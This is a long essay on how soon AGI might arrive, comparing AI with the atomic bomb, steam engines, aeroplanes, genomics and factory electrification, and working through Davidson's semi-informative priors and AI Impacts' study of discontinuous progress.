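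Roland and Shiman contrast Strategic Computing with Apollo, whose managers had all the components in hand or within reach and mainly had to make them fit together. Strategic Computing needed components that nobody had invented, and setting a schedule doesn't give people the knowledge to invent them.

The programme also went through at least eight management schemes, Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and budget cuts followed. But the speech researchers worked under the same agency and did well, so bad management probably isn't the main reason the vision work fell short. The programme's funding of a hundred million dollars a year was about 0.002 percent of US GDP in the late 1980s, one two-hundredth of Apollo's share at its peak. An Apollo-sized effort might have got further, though it's hard to see how. The planned computers would have been about a thousand times slower than Moravec's estimate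 for the brain, and the planners were relying on expert systems. Interest in neural networks came and went before the programme ended.

Levin and Maas accept that the same mistake could happen again. They say that even if nine sprints out of ten start too early, the tenth would still matter. That is a fair reason for governments to pay attention, but if most sprints start too early, a sprint by itself is poor evidence of a runway.

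### Six signs of a runway

Levin and Maas propose six things to look for. The last column is a judgement about where AI stands in late 2026.

| Sign | What would count | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-problems | A list of parts that would add up to AGI | Targets and dates, but no agreed list |
| Production function | A known return on extra compute, data and training time | Good for predicting text, poor for general ability |
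| Capital | Progress depends on things money can buy | Very largely |
| Parallelism | Several ways round each obstacle | Many experiments, mostly on similar models |
| Feedback | Quick tests of new ideas | Fast for code, slow for long jobs |
| Behaviour | Sudden changes in spending or policy | Enormous growth in spending |

The production function is the most interesting of these, because AI has half of one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as training compute grew, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore leaves:

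**10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89 of the error**

A developer can estimate what an 11 percent reduction in error will cost, but nobody knows how low the error must go before a model can run a company, or whether lowering it would ever be enough. Fermi's team had a similar curve and also knew that the reaction would sustain itself when k reached 1.

Some evidence on parallelism comes from OpenAI, which in August 2026 restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, for security reasons. In the following week, the chips that researchers allotted to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that extra work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. Levin and Maas thought it would be a sign of a small surface area if scientists couldn't say how to use a bigger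 budget, and OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have that problem. But this doesn't show that the other experiments were worth running.

### Does the science have to come first?

Levin and Maas base their picture on the atomic bomb, where physicists understood the reaction before anyone built a factory. Other technologies worked before scientists could explain them. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water from a mine by 1712, and James Watt conceived a much more efficient one in 1765. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850.

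AI researchers argued about this in 2017. Ali Rahimi, accepting a prize at the field's main conference for an old paper he wrote with Ben Recht, said that machine learning had become alchemy, because people relied on tricks that worked without knowing why. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because it had led researchers to neglect working neural networks for more than ten years when nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

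LeCun's history is a bit selective. Turing's paper on computability came twelve years before a stored-program computer ran, and James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves before anyone produced them on purpose. Even Newcomen's engine relied on the discovery by seventeenth-century experimenters that air exerts pressure. Cold water condensed the steam in its cylinder, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. In most of these cases, some science came before the machine and some came after.

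What the later science gave engineers was a limit. Carnot's reasoning leads to this formula, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

**maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)**

Before Carnot, engineers improved steam engines for a century without knowing how much better an engine could get. Under Carnot's limit, an engine with steam at 100°C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 40°C (313 degrees) can turn at most 16 percent of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed about half a percent and Watt's perhaps 3. With steam at 200°C the limit rises to 34 percent, so engineers could also see from the formula what to change.

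AI developers are in that position now. Newcomen didn't need thermodynamics to build his steam engine, so the lack of a theory of intelligence doesn't show that AGI is far off, but it does leave developers unable to work out how far they have to go. A language model that makes mistakes can still earn money, just as a bad steam engine could still pump out a mine, whereas a partly working atomic bomb would have been useless. AI can therefore improve for years on its earnings, with no moment when the theory is settled and the sprint begins. Levin and Maas's three possibilities don't really allow for this.

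In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. He wasn't asking people to wait for theory, and he said that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. The following year, he and his colleagues proposed removing parts of a system one at a time to see which ones mattered, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. That is close to how the Wrights used their wind tunnel. Rahimi also conceded that alchemy had worked, since alchemists had invented ways to dye cloth and make glass. But they also thought they could turn other metals into gold, and their successes with glass gave them no way to tell that making gold was different.

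Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) suggests another comparison, with cryptography before Claude Shannon's theory and the work of Diffie and Hellman. People had been making codes for centuries, some of them good, but had little way of knowing which ones an enemy could break.

### AI that does AI research

Levin and Maas assumed that money buys hardware much more reliably than it buys discoveries, because hiring twice as many brilliant researchers doesn't produce twice as many ideas. That might change if AI could do the research, because a laboratory could then add researchers by buying chips. The surface area would grow even if no human had worked out the theory.

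OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its target of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few came.

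These are big changes in how people work, but most of the figures measure effort. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 days show how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends a night on a bad idea adds to the total. OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have led to more experiments even without the agents.

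Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI says they generally rose between January and July. However, it used an AI system to judge the outcomes and left out tasks where the outcome was unclear. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced.

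According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI is targeting for 2028 would set its own research questions. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the company has published very little evidence that its agents can make these decisions.

Even very fast agents may speed up research less than one would expect, because the work they can't do remains. If they take over a share p of a researcher's work and do it s times faster, then:

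**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

As a made-up example, suppose agents do 60 percent of the work ten times faster. Research as a whole would then go 2.2 times faster (1 ÷ 0.46). Even if the agents did their share instantly, research would go only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. It also says that computing power may limit research more as other obstacles shrink, since an agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it may take thousands of chips for a week.

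OpenAI says many of its staff feel that agents are meaningfully speeding up their research. They may be right, but people are bad at judging this. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. When they could use AI tools they took 19 percent longer, yet afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is harder to dismiss, and a laboratory could test for the same error by giving agents to some research teams and not to others.

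### Are any discoveries still missing?

People who think that scaling and engineering will be enough cite AI's past progress. In a 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that throughout the history of AI, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge. Since then, larger models with more training have learned to write software and do difficult mathematics, which many experts had expected to need new ideas. On this view, the remaining problems are ones that a large number of engineers can be expected to solve.

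Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models were a dead end, because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. His essay supports methods that scale, but it doesn't follow that language models are the right method.

Others think a few discoveries are still missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs on top of scaling. Ilya Sutskever, an early advocate of scaling at OpenAI, said in late 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research because models generalise much worse than people do. A person keeps getting better at a new job for months, but a model mostly stops learning when its training ends and then has to rely on notes or whatever fits into its working memory.

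If AI still needs one or two new ideas, more than engineering remains, however much money companies spend. But it is hard to know how many ideas are missing before anyone has had them. Engineers may also find a way to do without them, for example by giving models much better notes.

LeCun thinks the whole route is wrong. That is consistent with what he told Rahimi, since he never said that every piece of engineering leads somewhere. One of his arguments is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second:

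**16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes**

That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that a machine can't learn how the physical world behaves from text alone, and he wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in it. But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and children born blind grow up to be intelligent with far less data.

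He also argues that a language model's mistakes build up, because it writes one token at a time and each depends on the ones before. If every token had a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the answer, and no mistake could be corrected, an answer of 10,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts (0.999^10,000). METR's time horizons show that models now do much better than that on long tasks. Either fatal mistakes are far rarer or models often notice and fix them, so the argument seems wrong, at least for software. It may still be right for work where mistakes go unnoticed for months.

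Many others shared LeCun's view, at least until recently. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and some of those people may have changed their minds. But the question was only about scaling, and laboratories have been changing their methods as well as scaling up, so good results from newer models don't necessarily prove the respondents wrong.

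## What do many past technologies show together?

People who disagree about whether AI still needs new discoveries can each point to an invention that supports their view. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after chemists discovered fission, while nobody completed one of Babbage's engines for more than 150 years. A larger collection of cases can show which is closer to typical, and whether an explanation that fits one invention, such as engine power for flight, also fits others.

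Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are more philosophical disagreements about how technology changes than factual disagreements about AI itself. Counting cases could settle some of these disagreements, but someone still has to choose which cases to count.

Inventions that never arrived are easy to miss because they leave few records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start 100 ambitious projects, of which 20 succeed after a median of 40 years and 80 never do. Someone who looks up famous inventions will find only the 20 successes and conclude that such projects take about 40 years. But a new project would have only a 10 percent chance of succeeding within 40 years, and an 80 percent chance of never succeeding. Unfinished projects such as fusion power cause a similar problem, because they have no completion date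 to include in an average. Bradshaw and Lienert's collection of early gliders and aeroplanes is unusual because it includes dozens of machines that barely flew.

### Looking for sudden jumps

Some people expect AI to improve gradually and others expect a sudden jump. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often other technologies had jumped. The researchers picked inventions that looked like good candidates for a jump, chose a measurable feature of each, and gathered old records of it. They used the rate of progress in the earlier records to predict the next one. A discontinuity is a jump above that prediction, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

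In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new device reaches 800 units:

**(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years**

At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five years, so the device came 95 years early.

Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Many of these jumps came from patchy data in which nobody could really say what the earlier trend had been, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke from its trend. Only ten events produced jumps that were both clear and at least a hundred years long. Here are four of the trends:

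| Measure | Period | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per unit of weight | up to 1945 | about 7,000 years, from the first nuclear weapons |
| Aeroplane speed records | 1903–1976 | 19 years, from the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956 |
| Rating of the best chess program | 1984–2018 | none of more than ten years |
| Errors in labelling images | 2010–2012 | none of more than ten years |

The last row covers AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for Krizhevsky's team. It persuaded many researchers to take up deep networks, but Grace (2020), summarising the findings for AI Impacts, puts it only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend is based on two years of contest results, which are too few to show much.

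Ten years is also a high threshold for AI. If time horizons double every four months, a jump of two years' progress would be six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. That would matter greatly to anyone using the models, but it wouldn't count as a discontinuity in this study.

### The trend and the measure both matter

The size of a jump depends on how the researcher draws the earlier trend. Grace gives rough figures for explosives. Weight for weight, their power relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, then reached 4,500 in 1945. If the earlier growth was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and the bomb was ahead by:

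**500 × log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 5,600 years**

If the earlier growth followed a straight line, the bomb was about 3 million years ahead of the trend. The jump is enormous whichever trend is used. The choice of trend matters much more for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend for Royal Navy ships. But the Navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

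Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per pound than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosive power cheaper, though its evidence on cost is weak. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, carried short messages at a speed about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

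Gradual progress can also produce a jump in a record when a technology has to pass a threshold before it qualifies. The Wrights' 1903 Flyer was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes then got faster for sixteen years without having the range to cross. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the record liner. That put the Atlantic speed record centuries ahead of its earlier trend, although the record for aeroplane speed made no such jump that year.

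Something similar could happen with AI in jobs where doing only part of the work is no use. For example, if a company can use an AI accountant only once it handles the whole job, the company may notice years of steady improvement all at once. Grace argues that people could have foreseen some such jumps. An unpowered missile has to travel very fast to cross an ocean, so anyone watching the speed and range of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would be far faster than any bomber.

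Other jumps had little to do with new knowledge, so they are better evidence of how much people will spend than of how quickly they can invent. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* because he thought a giant ship was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The Egyptians built pyramids far taller than any earlier building, and nobody built anything more than 20 percent taller than the pyramids until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

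The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the count of 20 out of 38 is a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain them. Even in this set, clear jumps of a hundred years or more accounted on average for only 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The upper bound applies to a technology about which one knows nothing special, so someone with separate evidence that AI has a threshold like the critical size of Fermi's pile could reasonably put the chance of a jump higher.

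### First versions usually work badly

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) describes noticing, while working through such cases at AI Impacts, that the first version of a major technology was almost always close to useless. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic but crash-landed in Ireland.

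Inventors who only want a device to work at all can sacrifice everything else, which makes the job easier. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors were working on designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right. The atomic bomb is the best exception Korzekwa knows of. Its builders had so little fuel and time that they solved many of the practical problems before testing anything.

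Progress on a technology often sped up after the first version appeared. The brightest artificial light available doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years, a roughly billionfold increase. Surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the invention. Computer chips are a clear counterexample, since they improved at a fairly steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology.

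Korzekwa also found that major advances tended to follow a period of faster progress, and that experts disagreed about what would work until someone succeeded. Before the laser, explosive argon flashes were already brighter than every earlier lamp. Few of the researchers trying to build a laser expected Maiman's design to work.

If AI follows the same patterns, the first system to do an important task will probably do it badly, but a much better one could appear soon afterwards. A poor demonstration would then be weak evidence that practical use is far off.

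Korzekwa didn't test these patterns statistically, and he put the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. The pattern about first versions also depends on what counts as the first. Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was useful straight away, which makes it an exception, but the pattern holds if Thomas Savery's earlier and much worse steam pump counts as the first version.

The absence of failures from the list distorts the pattern of quick improvement even more. A technology whose first version was bad and stayed bad probably never became major, so nobody would think to list it.

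### From a paper to a product

To study how science turns into inventions, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers in *The Dual Frontier* (2017). Of the papers cited at least once, 80 percent connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61 percent of patents connected back to a paper. Linked papers and patents were typically two to four citations apart, so science usually reached an invention through other people's work.

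Thirty-nine percent of patents had no traceable link to a paper, which fits LeCun's point that inventors don't always wait for theory. But an inventor can rely on science without citing it, or cite a paper that made no difference to the invention. Many patented inventions also never become products.

For a 1991 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries. The firms estimated that without recent academic research they would have developed about 11 percent of their new products much later or not at all. For these products, the average delay between the research and the first sale was about seven years. But Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before each product, so his method excluded longer delays.

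Delays look much longer in medicine. In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues examined 32 treatments that very widely cited studies had claimed were effective. The median time from a treatment's discovery to its first such study was 24 years.

That sample contains only treatments that progressed far. A 2003 study by some of the same researchers followed up 101 papers from leading journals of 1979–1983 that claimed a discovery with clear medical promise. About twenty years later, only five of the discoveries had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors were using just one of those widely. Someone who knew only the 2008 result might expect nearly half of such discoveries to have succeeded by then.

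Delays in AI depend heavily on which paper one counts from. AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, while ChatGPT came about five years after the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

### A forecast from seventy years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tries to forecast AGI from history of this kind and almost nothing else. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Since then this person has heard only how much effort people were putting into AI and that nobody had built AGI. What chance should they give AGI by the end of 2036? (Davidson's definition of AGI is a little stricter than the one used so far, because the AI must also cost no more than a person doing the same work.)

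He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of times it has risen before. After n years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that it will arrive in the next year, as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before starting. This chance is far too high in the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, people at Dartmouth would have had to give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

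Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the start date, usually 1956
- what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year
- the first-year chance, p, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds
- the number of "virtual successes", which sets how slowly failures change the estimate

With one virtual success, which Davidson uses for most of his results, the chance in the next year after n failed years is:

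**1 ÷ (1/p + n)**

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. To find a more sensible value, Davidson looks at four reference classes:

| Past cases | First-year chance they suggest | How informative Davidson finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat |
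| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least |

The data are best for mathematical conjectures, but proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI. The most relevant class contains 11 successful research efforts, with a median time of 75 years, but it has the worst problem with missing failures. Under the rule, there is a 50 percent chance of success within 1/p − 1 years, so a median of 75 years implies a p of 1/76. Davidson's preferred value of 1/300 implies a median of 299 years, about four times as long. He chose a lower p partly because his list leaves out failures and partly because AGI may be unusually hard. Both are good reasons, but nobody has counted the failures, so the size of the correction is a guess.

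If 2026 ends without AGI, researchers will have failed for 70 years. With a p of 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is then:

**1 ÷ (300 + 70) = 1/370, or about 0.27 percent**

The chance of another failure is 369/370 in 2027, 370/371 in 2028 and so on, up to 378/379 in 2036. Multiplied together, these fractions cancel to 369/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. In 2021 the same inputs gave 16/379, or 4.2 percent, because sixteen years were left instead of ten.

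Other values of p give very different answers:

| First-year chance | Years until success is as likely as not, counted from 1956 | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The long record of failure matters less than people often assume, because it does little to lower an estimate that was already low. Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's estimate of the annual chance of success from 50 percent to 1.4 percent, but they cut a starting estimate of 1/300 by only about a fifth, to 1/370. A forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson concludes that someone who gives AGI a very low chance must be relying on a prior belief that it is extremely hard, or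 on evidence the model leaves out.

The start date and the number of virtual successes matter less when p is small. If we start counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, there are only 26 failed years, and the chance for 2027 rises from 1/370 to 1/326. If we use half a virtual success, each failure counts double, and the chance falls from 1/370 to 1/440.

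### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting each calendar year as one attempt is crude, since far more people work on AI now than in 1957, with far better computers. Davidson also counts an attempt each time the total years of work by AI researchers grow by 1 percent. Published papers suggest that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3 percent for American research in general. By this count, AI research has about two and a half times as many attempts a year as a typical field. This raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 8 percent.

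In another version, an attempt is a 1 percent increase in the training compute of the largest AI model, so tenfold growth in compute is about 231 attempts. Each attempt has a much smaller chance of success than 1/300, but attempts happen so often that the central estimate rises to 15 percent.

He combines the versions by giving each an initial weight of 30 percent and leaving 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. His overall estimate in 2021 was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent for 2036.

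Developers have since gone through the compute attempts much faster than he allowed for. In his cautious scenario, the price of computation falls a hundredfold by 2036 and spending on the largest training run rises from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 million. Together these would multiply GPT-3's compute by about 2,200, to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. On the model's logarithmic scale, that is nearly all of the growth in his cautious scenario for 2036, and about half of the growth in his most aggressive one, in which spending reaches $100 billion.

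In the model, all this growth counts as more failure. One compute version assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time the largest run reaches 10²⁴ operations, about what a brain performs in thirty years. That is some 18 factors of ten more than a dollar would have bought in 1956, where the count begins. Grok 4 was nearly 21 factors of ten above the same starting point. If the largest run now grows another thousandfold, the chance that it produces AGI is about:

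**3 ÷ (18 + 21 + 3) ≈ 7 percent**

Erdil's calculation gave 20 percent for a thousandfold increase. Unlike Davidson, he assumed an upper limit by which AGI was certain to have arrived.

### A model that ignores progress

An obvious objection is that an invention's chance of success isn't the same every year. Whatever the value of p, the rule makes AGI more likely to first arrive in 1957 than in any later year, which is absurd. Physicists in 1932, for example, had no chance of building an atomic bomb by 1933.

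Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic, and tests versions in which AGI needs several independent achievements. He keeps the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model. The chance then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly falls. With a p of 1/300 in the simple model, his 2021 estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent if AGI needs two achievements, and to 6.9 percent if it needs a hundred.

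So the objection hardly changes the estimate, but only because these versions include no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. People who argue about AGI usually think they know something about that number. If Hassabis is right that one or two breakthroughs remain, the chance should be higher than if fifty remain.

The model also leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson calculated in 2021 that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. That reduction applies even though language models improved greatly during those years.

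This would be a ridiculous way to reach a final forecast, but Davidson means the result as a starting point, for people to adjust with other evidence. Suppose AI's progress since 2020 was five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it was if AGI isn't. The adjustment multiplies the odds by five:

**(4.6 ÷ 95.4) × 5 ≈ 0.24, which is a probability of about 19 percent**

If the progress was only twice as likely, the estimate is 9 percent, and if it was ten times as likely, 33 percent. These ratios are invented, but the disagreement is largely about what the ratio should be. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route, so he would presumably put the ratio close to one, which would leave the estimate almost unchanged.

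History could in principle show how often rapid progress came shortly before a technology succeeded and how often it came before a long stall, as in fusion, where progress was rapid until the mid-1990s. But working out that ratio requires a good list of technologies that stalled or failed, and nobody has one.

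## How long does a working invention take to become useful?

Davidson's calculation covers only the time until somebody builds AGI, but inventions usually take longer to become useful. Airlines began to make money from passengers alone about 33 years after the Wrights' first flight. American factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric motors. These delays had different causes, and only some of them apply to AI.

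### Aeroplanes after 1905

By October 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles, but they then stopped flying for two and a half years. They didn't want rivals to see the machine before they had a buyer, and buyers didn't want to pay for a machine they hadn't seen. In December 1907 the U.S. Army advertised for a flying machine that could carry two people, stay up for an hour, hold enough fuel for 125 miles and average 40 miles per hour. The army also required that an intelligent person be able to learn to fly it in a reasonable time.

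Wilbur flew in public in France in August 1908, and Orville began the Army's trials near Washington in September. On 17 September a propeller cracked and the aeroplane crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army gave the brothers nine months to try again (Bradsher, 2019, *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*). In July 1909 Orville kept a passenger in the air for over an hour, then flew a ten-mile course at 42.6 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Army paid $25,000 for the aeroplane, plus a $5,000 bonus for speed.

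The aeroplane had passed every test, but it wasn't much use. It was the Army's only one for nearly two years, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer* says the Army retired it by March 1911, after several crashes. The trials had shown what it could do in good weather. The Wrights put off the speed test twice because of wind and storms, but an army at war can't wait for the weather to improve.

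| Year | Aircraft | Speed (mph) | Range (miles) | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Wright Flyer | 37 | 24 | pilot |
| 1909 | Wright Military Flyer | 43 | 125 required | pilot and passenger |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy, a converted bomber | about 115, with a tailwind | 1,890 | crew of two |
| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | about 100 | about 500 | about 12 passengers |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | about 190 | up to 1,500 | 21 passengers |

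Military spending during the First World War funded much of the improvement between 1909 and 1919. The countries at war built roughly 200,000 aircraft, and by 1918 the best fighters had engines of more than 200 horsepower. Armies found aeroplanes useful for scouting as early as 1914, because an observer could see over a hill from even an unreliable aeroplane, and generals would accept losses that would have put an airline out of business.

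Airlines had a harder time. A daily service between London and Paris began in 1919, but in February 1921 British companies stopped flying for lack of money and resumed only with a government subsidy. In the United States, airlines earned most of their income by carrying mail. C. R. Smith, who ran American Airlines, called the DC-3 the first aeroplane that could make money just by carrying passengers. It had a metal body, wheels that folded away and propellers with adjustable blades, and it flew between airports that had radio beacons and lights. At the start of the 1930s, more than 20 passengers died on American airlines for every 100 million miles that passengers travelled. By 1940 the figure was below five, which is still very high by modern standards.

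So the aeroplane took about eleven years to become useful to armies and 33 to become a business that could live on fares.

### Medicine after the genome

In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2010 people could take tests of their risk for as many as a dozen common conditions. They also predicted that by 2020 companies would be selling gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases.

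Ten-year reviews of the Human Genome Project were gloomy, in the New York Times and elsewhere. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease, using twelve years of records from about 19,000 women. Adding the variants didn't improve predictions, and asking about family history worked better. Francis Collins, who had led the project, wrote that year that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

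One problem was that reading DNA still cost too much. According to NHGRI, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $525 in 2022, so the cost halved roughly every fourteen months:

**log₂(95,000,000 ÷ 525) ≈ 17.5 halvings in just under 21 years**

Researchers also lacked large collections of DNA linked to medical records. Most common diseases depend on thousands of variants whose effects are too small to detect in a few hundred patients. By 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues had data on hundreds of thousands of people and could identify the 8 percent whose inherited risk of coronary disease was at least three times that of everyone else.

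Drugs took longer, even when the science went well:

| Treatment | Genetic discovery | First approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemurafenib, for melanoma | 2002 | 2011 | 9 |
| PCSK9 inhibitors, for high cholesterol | 2003 | 2015 | 12 |
| Casgevy, for sickle-cell disease | 2007–8 | 2023 | about 15 |

Researchers made all three discoveries with help from the genome sequence. All three are successes, so they don't show how many other discoveries led nowhere. Even so, most melanomas start growing again within a year or so on vemurafenib alone, and Casgevy requires chemotherapy and has an American list price of $2.2 million. The prediction about drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure by 2020 looks mostly wrong. Cheap sequencing helped researchers find targets sooner, but it couldn't shorten trials that have to follow patients for five years.

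### Why electric motors did so little at first

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. Devine (1983) found in *From Shafts to Wires* that when factories got electric motors in about 1883, owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else unchanged.

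Later they divided the machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a shorter shaft. This typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of what it cost to make a product. At best, then, the owner saved:

**25% × 3% = 0.75% of total cost**

The large gain came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work followed. They could also move a machine without stopping its neighbours, and run cranes where the belts had been. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from factories that had made the change. Many were producing at least a fifth more without adding space, machines or workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

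Engineers knew this in 1901, but most factories waited until the 1920s, partly because toolmakers had designed lathes and drills for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for individual motors. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Cheap power from central stations was still rare too, and in 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves.

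But David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) attributes most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. An owner who had paid for a multi-storey building full of shafts would lose money by tearing it down. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning its shafts with electric motors in 1962.

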